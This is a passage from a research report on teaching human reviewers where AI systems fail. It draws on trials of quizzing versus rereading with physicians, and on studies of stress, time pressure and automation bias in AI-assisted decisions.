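Suppose a contract agent makes 60 errors in 1,000 summaries, and 30 of them are among the 90 contracts with handwritten amendments. Coverage is 30/60, because these contracts account for half of all errors. The error ratio is also 30/60, because the agent gets 30 of these contracts wrong and 60 right, so it fails on one in three. A reviewer who learned that the agent often fails on handwritten amendments could catch half the errors by checking 9 per cent of the work.

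Real errors may not be so concentrated. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five types of problem, which together accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such type, which accounted for 11.2 per cent. Someone who had learned that type perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89 per cent of GPT-4o's errors. A lower threshold, or another way of sorting the problems, might reveal more patterns, and results from two outdated models can't establish a trend. Still, if better systems make fewer errors of any one kind, people will gain less from memorising where those systems fail.

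### Feeling that one understands

In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people were too confident until they saw their quiz results. In the robot trial, people rated their understanding of the skateboard task lower than their understanding of the delivery task (3.34 against 3.90 out of 5), and their predictions for the skateboard task were indeed worse. But while their predictions differed significantly between the three ways of teaching, their ratings didn't (p = 0.41).

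This is probably because everyone did both tasks and could compare them, while each person was taught in only one way. Overseers are usually in the same position. They may notice that they understand one part of a system less well than another, but they can't tell how much they would have learned from a different course.

People may dislike a course with tests. On the skateboard task, those who had tests and feedback without remedial lessons rated the teaching as less usable than did those who only watched demonstrations (2.64 against 3.21). Several said they wanted more examples to clear up their confusion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people find it frustrating to discover a gap in their knowledge and get no further help with it. While piloting the later study, Narayan noticed that people often found a test more informative when it confirmed what they already thought.

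Whether ratings are useful may also depend on how good the system's explanations are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort line graphs into two classes. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the line had a peak or a valley, and coloured highlighting was supposed to mark that stretch. People made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. Some saw highlighting that was always in the right place, while for others it overlapped the right place by 85, 70 or 55 per cent.

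People's ratings of the explanations, including how well the explanations helped them understand the AI, correlated with their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Overseers normally can't check how faithful an explanation is, so they can't know whether to trust their sense that they understand the AI.

After twenty rounds of practice with feedback, many people still did little better than guessing. With fully correct highlighting, the average score on the final test was 69 per cent, where guessing would give 50, but this average combined a group who did very well with another who were close to guessing. With 55 per cent overlap, the average was 52.5 per cent. Some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. If reviewers keep failing the same quiz question, telling them the rule may work better than sending more examples.

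### Studies with domain experts

These experiments mostly tested crowd workers, and several used tasks that deliberately ruled out domain knowledge. The 2021 study by Mozannar and colleagues also tested crowd workers, although its mathematical model treats people as experts by assuming that their skill at the task stays fixed while they learn when to rely on the AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taught practising experts where an AI system fails and then tested them weeks later.

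Recent research with practitioners has mostly measured whether they follow an AI's advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers and radiography students tended to adopt the AI's diagnosis, which made them less accurate in some cases. Their trust in it fell after they saw its feedback, so they had evidently noticed that it made mistakes, but people can trust a system less in general without knowing which images to be careful with.

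A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent correctly when it was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong.

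Experience helped somewhat, but the experts still got more than half of these cases wrong. Nobody had taught them when the system would fail, and after the first ten mammograms they had good reason to think it wouldn't fail.

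## Randomised trials with practising physicians

Researchers have tried retrieval testing more directly on physicians than on any other experts. In five randomised trials, practising doctors answered quiz questions about a course they had attended or about their specialty in general, then took a final test weeks, months or years later.

Three of the trials compared quizzing with rereading. McConnell, Azzam and colleagues (*Effectiveness of Test-Enhanced Learning in Continuing Health Sciences Education*, 2015) recruited 83 physicians after a teaching session on constipation. Theirs was the earliest of the trials to report no benefit. McConnell, Hou and colleagues (*Does testing enhance learning in continuing medical education?*, 2018) repeated the comparison with two quizzes at a course in internal medicine. Larsen, Butler and colleagues (*The effects of test-enhanced learning on long-term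 retention*, 2015) followed physicians who had attended courses at the annual meeting of the American Academy of Neurology.

The other two trials compared quizzing with either no quiz or no repetition. *Testing Test-Enhanced Continuing Medical Education* (2018) reports a trial at a conference in Toronto. *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2024) reports a much larger trial with American family physicians and residents (doctors still training in a specialty).

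| Trial | Sample | Compared with | Quizzes | Feedback | Final test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McConnell and colleagues, 2015 | 56 finished | Rereading | One, short answers | Apparently none | After 4 weeks, new questions | 42.5% against 41.2% |
| McConnell and colleagues, 2018 | 49 finished | Rereading | Two, multiple choice | None | After 8 weeks, new questions | 75% against 77% |
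| Larsen and colleagues | 35 finished | Rereading | Four, short answers | Yes | After 5.5 months, same questions | 55% against 46% |
| *Testing Test-Enhanced Continuing Medical Education* | 126 with complete data | No quiz | Two, multiple choice | On the second only | After 4 weeks, clinical cases | 0.46 standard deviations higher |
| *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* | 26,258 randomised | No repetition | Six questions, repeated once or twice | Yes | Repeated questions in 2022, reworded ones in 2023 | 58.0% against 43.2%, then 58.3% against 52.4% |

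### Quizzes against rereading

Larsen and colleagues randomised the key points of a course instead of the people who took it. Each physician answered quizzes on some points, reread others, and never saw the rest again. The assignment varied between physicians, so one reread points that another was quizzed on. The same 35 physicians supplied the scores for all three conditions, so differences in ability between groups couldn't affect the result.

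This design gives all three quantities needed to isolate recall. The average final score was T = 55 per cent for quizzed facts, R = 46 per cent for reread facts and S = 44 per cent for facts with no further contact. Quizzing raised scores by 11 points over no further contact, and rereading raised them by 2, so quizzes with feedback added 9 points more than rereading. Physicians had scored 36 per cent before the courses, so after five and a half months they were still 19 points up on the quizzed facts and 10 points up on the reread ones. The 9-point difference is uncertain because the trial had so few people. The reported test statistic implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 15 points.

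McConnell and colleagues got a very different result in 2018. At lunchtime on the last day of a three-day course, each physician opened an envelope that held either a 20-question quiz or a handout with the same information. Four weeks later, the quiz group answered 20 new questions online, and the others reread the handout. Four weeks after that, everyone answered another 20 new questions. The new questions tested the same medical points but changed details of the case, so a 55-year-old plumber might become a 59-year-old electrician.

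The quiz group scored 2 points lower. To see how large a benefit the trial could have missed, we can work out a confidence interval from the two standard deviations, 9.9 points for the 26 people in the quiz group and 7.3 for the 23 who reread. The pooled standard deviation is

s = √[(25 × 9.9² + 22 × 7.3²) / 47] ≈ 8.8

and the standard error of the difference is

SE = 8.8 × √(1/26 + 1/23) ≈ 2.5

With 47 degrees of freedom, the 95 per cent interval is

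(75 − 77) ± 2.01 × 2.5 ≈ −2 ± 5

or from 7 points worse to 3 points better. This excludes the 9-point benefit that Larsen and colleagues found. It also excludes half a standard deviation, the average in Rowland's meta-analysis, which would be 4.4 points here. A benefit of 2 or 3 points is still possible, and so is some harm.

The trial was too small to reliably detect the benefit its planners were looking for. They calculated that 22 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of 0.55 standard deviations. The standard formula gives 53 per group for an effect of that size. It gives 22 for an effect of 0.88, the larger of two figures they had taken from a meta-analysis. With 49 people in total, they had slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting 0.55. The interval excludes an average benefit only because the quiz group did worse.

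The 2015 trial is even less informative. Its abstract gives no standard deviations, but a difference of 1.3 points with a p-value of 0.71 implies a confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 8 points better, which includes a benefit of half a standard deviation. Pooling the two trials gives an estimate close to zero, with an upper limit of about a third of a standard deviation. If all three trials had the same true effect, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Larsen's result and the other two only about 3 times in 100. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance alone, though the evidence isn't overwhelming.

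### Whether the benefit belongs to novices

After the first null result, McConnell and colleagues suggested that the testing effect might be specific to novices, who lack experts' strong network of associations. Laboratory research suggests several mechanisms that could make the effect smaller in experts, but the neurology trial is hard to reconcile with the effect disappearing. After the second null result, McConnell and colleagues cautioned against the novice explanation because the physicians in the neurology trial had finished medical school long before and still gained from quizzes.

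A weaker version, that quizzes help experts only with material that is new to them, would fit the neurology courses and perhaps the 2018 course, but not the 2015 trial. The physicians in the neurology courses got almost two thirds of the pretest wrong, so they had a lot to learn. Those in the 2018 course may already have known most of the material, because it covered angina, heart attacks, smoking and cholesterol, which general physicians deal with constantly, but nobody tested them beforehand. The physicians in the 2015 trial scored only about 42 per cent on the final test, so they also had plenty to learn, and the quiz didn't help them.

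Doctors may also get recall practice from treating patients. Someone who reread the handout on angina and then treated three people with angina has recalled the treatment three times without a quiz. This would narrow the difference between the two groups. McConnell and colleagues raise the possibility, but they had no record of which patients each doctor saw. If this explanation is right, experience does reduce the benefit of a quiz, but only for knowledge that doctors keep using at work.

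Feedback is a more likely explanation. Larsen's physicians got it and those in the 2018 trial didn't, although several said they would have liked to know how they had done. McConnell and colleagues withheld it to measure the effect of recall alone. In Rowland's analysis, quizzes without feedback had almost no advantage over rereading when people recalled half the material or less. The doctors in the 2015 trial may well have been in that range, since they got fewer than half the final questions right, though they presumably knew more on the day of the session. Students in their position would probably have gained little from the quiz either. The explanation fits the 2018 trial less well because the scores were much higher.

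The number of quizzes could also matter. Larsen's physicians took four, a week apart, while McConnell's took one or two. A single recall period helped the students who read about sea otters, so one quiz should normally still give some benefit, but that benefit could be too small to detect with 50 people.

Multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 quiz asked for short answers, but it may have contributed in 2018. Larsen (2018) reports in *Planning Education for Long-Term Retention* that multiple-choice practice has sometimes been no better than rereading and sometimes clearly better, probably depending on how much reasoning the questions require. McConnell and colleagues used short patient cases, a format that had worked as well as short answers with medical students. But they suspect that changing the patient from a plumber to an electrician didn't make experienced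 doctors think very hard. The average benefit of recognition practice in Rowland's analysis was 0.36, which is at the upper limit of what the 2018 result allows.

Dropout is an unlikely cause. About a third of the physicians in each of McConnell's trials left before the final test. In 2018 the losses were almost identical in the two groups. In 2015 the quiz group lost 37 per cent and the other group 28 per cent, which could have biased the result in either direction. In the neurology trial, each participant was quizzed on some material and reread the rest, so anyone who left was missing from both sides of the comparison. Dropout therefore limits how widely that result applies but can't easily create the difference.

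The favourable result has a weakness. Larsen and colleagues used the same questions in the pretest, the quizzes and the final test, whereas McConnell and colleagues wrote new questions each time. A physician who has seen the same question and its answer four times may remember that answer without being able to use the fact elsewhere. In an experiment by Wooldridge (2014), people who took quizzes on a college biology textbook did much better on final questions identical to those in the quizzes. Fraundorf and colleagues list this experiment among the studies in which recalling some facts from a text did not help with related ones.

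The large trial with family physicians gives a rough idea of how much this matters. There, the advantage was 14.8 points on repeated questions and 5.9 points on reworded ones a year later. If Larsen's 9 points shrank in the same proportion, about 4 would remain, which is well within the 2015 interval and just outside the 2018 one. The comparison is crude because the reworded questions also came after a longer delay.

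No trial with practising experts has found that recall beats rereading on new questions, but the trials don't show that the testing effect fails in experts. Both null results came from trials with few quizzes, new final questions and, it seems, no feedback. The trial with the positive result differed in all three ways, and three small trials are too few to identify which difference was responsible. A trial that combined Larsen's four quizzes and feedback with McConnell's new questions could identify it.

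### Quizzes against nothing

The other two trials are more encouraging for a firm, but they reveal less about why quizzes work. In Toronto, one group of physicians took an online multiple-choice test without feedback before a workshop and another with feedback 14 days after it. The control group took neither. Four weeks after the conference, the tested physicians scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the control group on questions about clinical cases.

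Recall is only one possible reason for the result. The second test showed people the correct answers, which the control group never saw again. People may also have learned from the first test what to listen for in the workshop, and 65 per cent of those who responded said it had improved their learning. A page of key points, sent at the same two times, might have had some of the same effects. The reported interval, 0.26 to 0.67, is also narrower than 126 people counted once each would give (about 0.11 to 0.81), possibly because some people contributed results from more than one workshop.

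*The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* used a programme that the American Board of Family Medicine runs for its members. Wingrove, Bazemore and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Knowledge Self-Assessment Engagement and Family Medicine Board Examination Outcomes*. Physicians get 25 multiple-choice questions each quarter and rate their confidence in every answer. They then immediately see whether they were right, with a detailed explanation and references. They have no time limit and may look things up.

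Most participants in the trial were asked six of their earlier questions again, once or twice, over the next five quarters. The computer prioritised questions that a physician had answered confidently but wrongly. The control group had no repeats. In the quarter after the repetitions ended, physicians who had seen the questions again got 58.0 per cent right, compared with 43.2 per cent in the control group, a difference of about one question in six. A year later, everyone answered reworded versions of the original six questions. The physicians who had repeated questions scored 58.3 per cent and the control group scored 52.4 per cent.

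With more than 26,000 people, chance is not a plausible explanation for either difference. The second is particularly impressive because at least 12 months had passed since the last repetition and the wording had changed. But the control group attempted the six questions fewer times and also read the explanations fewer times. In the terms used for the laboratory experiments, the trial measures T − S and can't separate the effects of recall and rereading. Physicians could also look up answers, so the trial tests memory less strictly than a closed-book exam.

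In the neurology trial, rereading accounted for only 2 of the 11 points that separated quizzed facts from facts people never saw again. If the same were true of family physicians, recall with feedback would explain most of their gain. That is reasonable to suspect, but the materials, questions and delays differed.

A second repetition raised scores further. Physicians who saw the questions twice more scored 62.2 per cent in 2022, against 51.8 per cent for those who saw them once more. On the reworded questions in 2023, they scored 60.1 against 55.7 per cent. The second repetition added at least as much as the first, which is better than laboratory research on diminishing returns would suggest. It made no meaningful difference which quarters the repetitions fell in.

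All these results concern test answers, but what doctors do with patients matters more. *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals* (Martinengo, Ng and colleagues, 2024) combined three trials that measured clinical behaviour and found that online teaching spread over time improved it by 0.67 standard deviations. *Does spaced education improve clinical knowledge among Family Medicine residents?* (Grad, Leger and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which primary care physicians who received spaced online teaching ordered fewer inappropriate screening tests for prostate cancer. However, two of the three trials combined in the 2024 review compared spaced teaching with the same sort of teaching given all at once, and the third compared it with nothing. Only two of the review's 23 trials studied practising physicians alone, and missing final results were the most common source of bias.

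### Confidence after repetition

Repetition also makes physicians more confident. Wang, Morgan and colleagues studied 16,751 family physicians in the same quarterly programme. Some received exact repeats of earlier questions, while others received "clones", different questions on the same concepts. According to Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025), confidence rose moderately after one exact repeat and a lot after two, but rose less with clones. The summary presents this as an improvement in how well confidence matches knowledge.

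The analysis focused on questions that physicians first got wrong and later got right. More confidence is welcome there, because the new answer is correct, but we'd also need to know how their confidence changed on questions they still got wrong. Suppose a physician repeats 100 questions she first got wrong, and now gets 60 right and 40 wrong. She felt sure of 30 per cent of her answers the first time and 80 per cent the second, and these percentages are the same for the questions she now gets right and those she still gets wrong. Among the 60 she now gets right, the number of answers she feels sure of has risen from 18 to 48, which looks like better self-knowledge, but it has also risen from 12 to 32 among the 40 she still gets wrong.

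Nothing in the summary suggests that this happened, and feedback makes it less likely. But an overseer who confidently expects the wrong output from an AI system will skip the check that would have caught the error. A quiz for reviewers should therefore record confidence on every answer, and the organiser should review confident mistakes first. The larger gain from exact repeats also calls for caution, since recognising a question may make people feel sure of their answer.

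### Doctors in training

Trials with residents don't give more consistent results than trials with experienced physicians, mainly because some of the resident trials didn't test recall. If only novices benefited from retrieval testing, one would expect the resident trials to be more consistent.

The clearest result comes from an earlier trial that Larsen describes in the 2018 review. Residents attended a teaching session on two neurological conditions. They then took short-answer tests with feedback on one condition and studied a review sheet on the other, three times, two weeks apart. Six months later they recalled an average of 13 per cent more about the condition they had been tested on. In the survey at the end, 91 per cent of respondents said they would be willing to take regular tests.

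Larsen also describes a study in which first-year medical students practised by examining actors who played patients, by answering short written questions, or by rereading. Six months later, those who had practised with actors did best in another encounter with an actor. On a written test, practising with actors and answering written questions worked equally well, and both beat rereading. A reviewer's job is more like the encounter than the written test, because she has to decide what to think about without a question to prompt her.

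*Spaced education in medical residents* (Matos, Petri and colleagues, 2017) reports a result that appears to support the novice explanation. At a hospital in the United States, all residents received weekly emails with the main points from their lectures. The researchers chose some points at random and repeated them in a monthly email. First-year residents (interns) were 17 per cent less likely to wrongly answer questions on the repeated points. More senior residents showed no benefit (relative risk 1.01).

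But the residents practised by reading emails, not by recalling what they had learned. They answered monthly quizzes, but these measured the outcome and covered repeated and unrepeated points equally. The result therefore can't show that recall practice stops working with experience. The evidence for a difference between interns and seniors is also weak. If repetition worked equally well for both, a difference that large would arise about 14 per cent of the time, judging from the published intervals. About 20 per cent of residents answered each quiz, and nobody knows how many had read the emails. In a survey before the study, only 22 per cent said they read the weekly email every week.

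In a trial by Grad and colleagues, residents at 12 Canadian training programmes got a phone app with 75 optional clinical cases, each with free-text questions and immediate feedback. At six of the programmes, chosen at random, the app also sent a weekly alert about a new case and reminders to repeat old ones. Over 67 weeks, the alerts made no statistically significant difference to how many cases residents completed. Average scores on the certification exam were 0.8 points higher with alerts, with an interval from 1.0 points lower to 2.6 points higher.

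Since the two groups did similar amounts of quizzing, we can conclude from the exam result that the alerts didn't work, but almost nothing about whether quizzing does. Of the 634 residents who agreed to take part, 40 per cent never completed a case in the app. In earlier interviews, residents had complained that there were too many alerts and that some were about topics unrelated to their current work.

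### Assessment throughout the year

Physicians who want to keep their certificates must take part in some form of assessment, which gives medical boards an advantage over the makers of an app. The American Board of Anesthesiology (2026) replaced its conventional exam in 2016 with MOCA Minute, a programme of regular questions with feedback. More than 40,000 anaesthesiologists now take part each year, and the board says it was the first specialty board to make this change.

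Programmes like this show that tens of thousands of busy experts can answer quizzes for years, but they are weaker evidence of how much the experts learn. In June 2026 the anaesthesiology board announced a study in which physicians improved substantially on repeated questions. Improvement on a repeated question reflects a combination of recall, feedback, recognising the question and anything people learned at work in the meantime.

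Wingrove and colleagues examined whether physicians who take part in the family medicine programme also do better elsewhere. Among 24,926 physicians, those who had completed all four quarterly quizzes in the year before their certification assessment scored higher on it than those who had completed none, after the researchers adjusted for previous exam scores. This held for physicians with low, middling and high previous scores. Among those who had completed at least two quizzes, completing all four was associated with better results only for physicians in the lower two thirds of previous scores.

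The narrower comparison may mean that the best-informed physicians gain less, but other explanations are possible. Physicians choose how many quizzes to take, so those who take all four may be more diligent. The strongest third may also have had less room to improve, or the difference may have been too small to detect. Physicians who spent longer on the explanations for questions they got wrong also did better on the later assessment, while time spent on explanations for correct answers made no difference. This fits the research on feedback, but conscientiousness could also explain it, since more conscientious people probably read more carefully.

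Boards are now looking at how to improve feedback. *Advancing Family Medicine Maintenance of Certification Through LLM Powered Adaptive Learning Feedback*, a conference paper from April 2026, says that physicians skim the standard explanations in about thirty seconds. It describes a planned pilot with 60 family physicians. Some will get fixed explanations, and others will discuss their wrong or highly confident answers with a language model. Because everyone will answer questions, the pilot can compare kinds of feedback but can't test whether quizzing works better than rereading.

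### From doctors to reviewers of AI

The doctors in these trials answered questions about their own field, but an expert reviewer may be a novice about the AI system. Even if the testing effect were limited to novices, a radiologist with twenty years of experience should benefit from a quiz on where her new scan tool fails. The null results are a better guide to what would happen if her hospital quizzed her on recognising a bleed.

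If the results arose because doctors practise recall at work, they may also apply to quizzes on faults that an overseer sees every day. Rare faults are more like the material in the neurology courses, which physicians knew little about beforehand.

Overseers would also have to apply what they remember to new cases. The best estimate for experts on reworded questions comes from the family medicine trial, where repetition raised scores by 5.9 points compared with no repetition. If a law firm's reviewers gained as much, they would correctly answer about six more of every 100 questions about the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar folders. They might catch fewer than six extra errors per 100 at work, where no question prompts them to think of the fault. Whether repeating questions is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed error does.

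About two and a half years after answering the original questions, the family physicians answered reworded versions. An AI agent could go through several updates in that time, so a firm would have to check its old questions more often than a medical board does.

A testing programme for AI overseers would also have to make sure that people take the quizzes. About a third of the physicians in three of the trials dropped out within weeks, even though they had volunteered. Short quizzes during paid working hours would probably work better than phone alerts. Fraundorf and colleagues also suggest ending each quiz with a few easy questions, because this made people in laboratory studies more willing to take another one.

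A firm could test whether quizzes beat rereading by copying Larsen's design, which needs far fewer people than a trial that splits them into groups. Suppose the law firm has 35 reviewers and knows of 30 faults in its agent. Each reviewer answers monthly questions with feedback on ten of the faults, reads solved cases about another ten, and gets an initial briefing but no reminders about the last ten. The faults assigned to each method rotate between reviewers. Six months later, everyone checks new summaries, some of which contain the faults.

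Reviewers might tell each other about the faults in their quizzes, which would make all three scores more alike and hide some of the benefit. Matos and colleagues avoided this by repeating the same points for everyone. The firm could do the same, but it would need enough faults to be confident that the quizzed ones weren't simply easier to remember.

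## Experiments on time pressure and stress

Many physicians dropped out of the quiz trials within weeks, and reviewers of AI output may be just as busy, so they might have to rush the quiz or the review. The evidence on rushed quizzes comes from memory experiments, and the evidence on rushed reviews comes from studies of stress and of decisions made with AI advice. None of the experiments below combined quizzing with time-pressured review of an AI system.

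### Rushing the quiz

A strict time limit would probably make a quiz less useful. If the bifurcation model is right, someone who runs out of time before recalling an answer gains nothing from that question unless feedback follows. In the earlier example, the reviewer with 20 facts to remember had to recall eight for a quiz to match rereading, so if a time limit cut her score from 12 to seven, rereading would be the better choice.

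Chan, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnitude of the Testing Effect Is Independent of Retrieval Practice Performance*, found no sign that a time limit reduces the benefit of practice tests. In one of their experiments, 63 students learned pairs such as "animal – bear". They then saw the category and the first two letters of the word, and had three, four or seven seconds to type the rest. About half of the students saw the right answer afterwards. For some pairs, everyone did maths problems instead of a practice test. A week later, they took a final test with no time limit.

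| Time limit in practice | Recalled in practice | Benefit after a week, no feedback | Benefit after a week, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% | 11 points | 22 points |
| 4 seconds | 57% | 13 points | 16 points |
| 7 seconds | 64% | 11 points | 21 points |

The benefit is how much better students remembered the pairs they had practised than the pairs they hadn't. Students recalled more words during practice when they had more time, but the extra time made no clear difference a week later. The results were similar in another experiment, where the final test came after 25 minutes.

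But these time limits may have been too mild to test the model properly. If people benefit only from the pairs they recall in practice, a benefit of 11 points at a success rate of 64 per cent means that recalling a pair raises the chance of remembering it later by 11/0.64, or about 17 points. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the benefit should be 0.5 × 17, or between 8 and 9 points. Only 32 students had no feedback, and an experiment of that size could easily miss a difference of two or three points. Two other experiments in the same paper provide stronger evidence against the model. Studying the pairs four times instead of once raised success in practice from about 50 to nearly 80 per cent, but the benefit without feedback rose by only one or two points.

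Some students may also have thought of the word in time but failed to type it. Because they didn't see the unpractised pairs again, the experiment measured T − S, the benefit over doing nothing. Chan and colleagues expect a comparison with restudy to show the same pattern with smaller benefits. They also avoided success rates below 30 per cent, so the worst case, a very hard quiz with a strict time limit and no feedback, remains untested.

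When people get feedback, extra time to search for the answer does not seem to help them remember it later. Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell (2016), in *Retrieval attempts enhance learning regardless of time spent trying to retrieve*, gave people 60 trivia facts to learn. For some facts, people saw the answer at once. For others, they first had 5, 10 or 30 seconds to think of it, without knowing in advance how long they would get. They came up with more answers when they had more time, but two days later they remembered the facts equally well whatever the time limit had been. They got 64 per cent right on these facts and 56 per cent on facts they had only read. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that effort strengthens memory, since a 30-second search presumably takes more effort than a five-second one.

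Time spent looking at the answer was more useful. In two further experiments, people remembered more after seeing it for seven seconds than for two.

A short limit also lets people answer more questions. Including the time people chose to spend on the answer, a question with a 5-second limit took about 12 seconds and one with a 30-second limit about 37. In ten minutes, someone could answer roughly 50 questions with the shorter limit or 16 with the longer one. But reading a fact took only 7 seconds, so a reader could have reread many of the facts in the time saved. The trivia experiment therefore didn't compare recall with rereading for the same amount of time.

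A firm that gives feedback could reasonably let reviewers move on to the answer after a short attempt, and then give them plenty of time to study it. But it shouldn't copy the experiments' time limits, because those were used for questions with short answers. The question about the two Harlow leases takes about ten seconds just to read, and a reviewer also has to work out how the agent would handle the whole folder. Nobody knows how much time a reviewer needs for that kind of question.

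### Remembering under stress

Pressure during a review could make a reviewer forget what she learned. *Retrieval practice protects memory against acute stress* (Smith, Floerke and Thomas, 2016) reported that recall practice prevents this kind of forgetting. In the experiment, 120 students at Tufts University saw 30 words and 30 pictures. Half then studied the items three more times, while the other half tried three times to recall them, without feedback.

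The next day, half of each group had to give impromptu speeches and do sums in front of two judges and three peers. The others did a calmer task of the same length. Five minutes after the task began, everyone recalled either the words or the pictures. They recalled the other set 20 minutes later, around the time when the stress hormone cortisol reaches its peak. On that later test, they remembered these average numbers of items out of 30:

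| | Calm | Stressed |
|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 8.8 | 7.1 |
| Studied once, recalled three times | 10.2 | 11.1 |

Under stress, students who had only studied remembered 1.7 fewer items on a later test, while those who had practised recall did no worse. Stress made no difference to either group on the first test. Smith and colleagues suggest that recall practice gives people several routes to a memory, so they can still reach it if cortisol blocks one.

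The result is uncertain because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss of 1.7 items runs from 0.03, which is close to zero, to 3.37. In a commentary on the experiment, Wolf and Kluge (2017) note that many other studies have found that stress impairs recall, but some have found that it has no effect or improves it.

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the full protection against stress. In *Criterial Learning is Not Enough*, Smith, Davis and Thomas (2018) had students learn 40 Swahili words until they had recalled most of them once, then either study the words more or practice recalling them more. In the first experiment, 113 students took the final test a day later, and neither stress nor the type of practice made any difference. In the second, 56 students took the test after a week. Those who had done the extra recall practice remembered an average of 10.2 words out of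 20, against 7.1 for the others, but both groups did worse after a stressful task than before it. Stress may not have caused all of that drop, since everyone took the calm test first and the second test used different words.

*Does retrieval practice protect memories against the amnesic effects of stress?* (Klier and Buratto, 2026) describes an experiment by Szőllősi and colleagues with a similar outcome. A week after learning, recall practice still produced better memory than restudy, but stress impaired memory after both. In Klier and Buratto's own experiment, 56 men practised recalling Swahili words and returned two days later. Some of them then held a hand in ice water and did mental arithmetic in front of an experimenter. Their cortisol rose, but they remembered as much as the men in the calm group. Nobody in the experiment learned by restudy, so we can't tell whether recall practice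 protected their memory or the stress would have done no harm anyway.

It helps to separate two claims. Let T and R be average scores after recall practice and after restudy, with the subscripts c for calm and s for stressed. One claim is that people who practised recall remember more under stress:

T_s > R_s

The other is that they lose less because of the stress:

T_c − T_s < R_c − R_s

In the 2016 experiment, recall practice led to better memory than restudy under stress and also protected memory from the effects of stress. Only the first result held in later experiments with a delay of a week. *Optimizing Memory in Non-Traditional Settings with Evidence-based Learning Strategies* (Mihaylova, 2025) combined the research and estimated the advantage of recall practice over restudy in stressful conditions at 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.71). The analysis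 did not confirm that the stressors impaired memory overall, so it is hard to say whether recall practice protects against them. A firm choosing a training method needs only the first result, because it wants its reviewers to remember as much as possible under stress.

Reviewers also have to draw conclusions from what they remember. *Retrieval practice prevents stress-induced inference impairment by restoring rapid memory reactivation* reports an experiment in which people had to link two things that they had learned to associate with a third. Stress made these inferences slower and less accurate, and recall practice removed the deficit. This is encouraging for an overseer who has to combine facts about an agent, but recall practice didn't improve inferences in the experiments by Tran and colleagues, which didn't involve stress.

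Learning an agent's faults through quizzes would plausibly help a reviewer remember them when she has 40 summaries to approve by five o'clock, but this is an inference from experiments done under quite different conditions. A deadline isn't the same as a speech in front of judges, and it may not raise her cortisol much. In the 2016 experiment, stress also impaired memory after 25 minutes, not immediately.

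### Remembering a fault and not acting on it

People under time pressure may rely on an AI more even if they remember that it makes mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* describes an online experiment in which trained pathology experts judged small sections of tissue images with and without an AI's suggestions, half of them under a time limit. The experiment looked at automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestions, and anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls people's estimates towards it. The experts relied on the AI more when they were short of time. They also relied on it more when they were more confident in their decisions, which is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that she has checked the output properly.

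Experts with more professional experience seemed to rely on the AI less. This could be because experience lets them judge an image quickly without the AI, or because it makes them trust their own opinion more. Neither explanation requires them to know where the AI fails. The experiment didn't teach or quiz the experts on the AI's weaknesses, so it can't show whether they could still have used such knowledge under the time limit.

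When people see an AI's recommendation also matters. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) compared showing the recommendation at the start with showing it only after people had given their own answer. Under time pressure, people were significantly faster when they saw it at the start. When they saw it afterwards, time pressure made them accept wrong advice slightly more often, but Swaroop and colleagues think this probably depended on how hurried people were at each stage.

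A firm could build recall practice into the work by asking reviewers to predict the agent's output before they see it. This resembles the slower arrangement in the experiment, so busy reviewers would probably skip it first. Separate quizzes at a quieter time may be more realistic.

To see why hurry matters to the value of a quiz, let r be the chance that a reviewer thinks of a fault when she meets a case where it applies, a the chance that she then checks for it, and d the chance that the check reveals the error. If she never checks without thinking of the fault, the share of these errors that she catches is

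r × a × d

Suppose that r = 0.6, a = 0.9 and d = 0.9 on a quiet day. She catches 49 per cent of the errors. A quiz that raises r to 0.8 increases this to 65 per cent, a gain of 16 points. On a busy day she skips more checks, and a falls to 0.4. She catches 22 per cent without the quiz and 29 per cent with it, a gain of 7 points. The quiz improves her memory by the same amount on both days, but the gain in errors caught is less than half as large on the busy day. These numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured this loss for overseers, but the benefit must shrink whenever people remember a fault and don't check for it.

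The remedies also differ. If reviewers skip checks because they have ninety seconds per summary, the firm has to give them more time, fewer summaries or an easier way to check. Another quiz would leave them with even less time.

When a reviewer misses an error, someone can ask her afterwards what the agent does with missing files. If she doesn't know, she needs to learn it. If she answers correctly, she may have decided not to check, or she may not have thought of the fault until the question reminded her. Asking what she was thinking about when she approved the summary could help show which happened, though people don't always remember their thoughts accurately. A trial comparing quizzing with rereading could measure both problems if it tested reviewers with and without a time limit and recorded which files they opened and which errors they caught.

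### Fitting quizzes into the working week

Even a good quiz takes time that reviewers could spend on reviewing. Suppose the quiz takes ten minutes a month, and opening a folder to compare it with the summary takes two minutes. Without the quiz, a reviewer could check five more folders. If she approves 1,000 summaries a month without opening the folders, five random checks will catch an average of 0.5 per cent of the errors. A quiz that leads her to catch an extra 5 per cent would be a much better use of the time. But if she approves only 40 summaries a month, five checks will catch an average of 12.5 per cent of the errors, so opening the folders would be better than taking the quiz.

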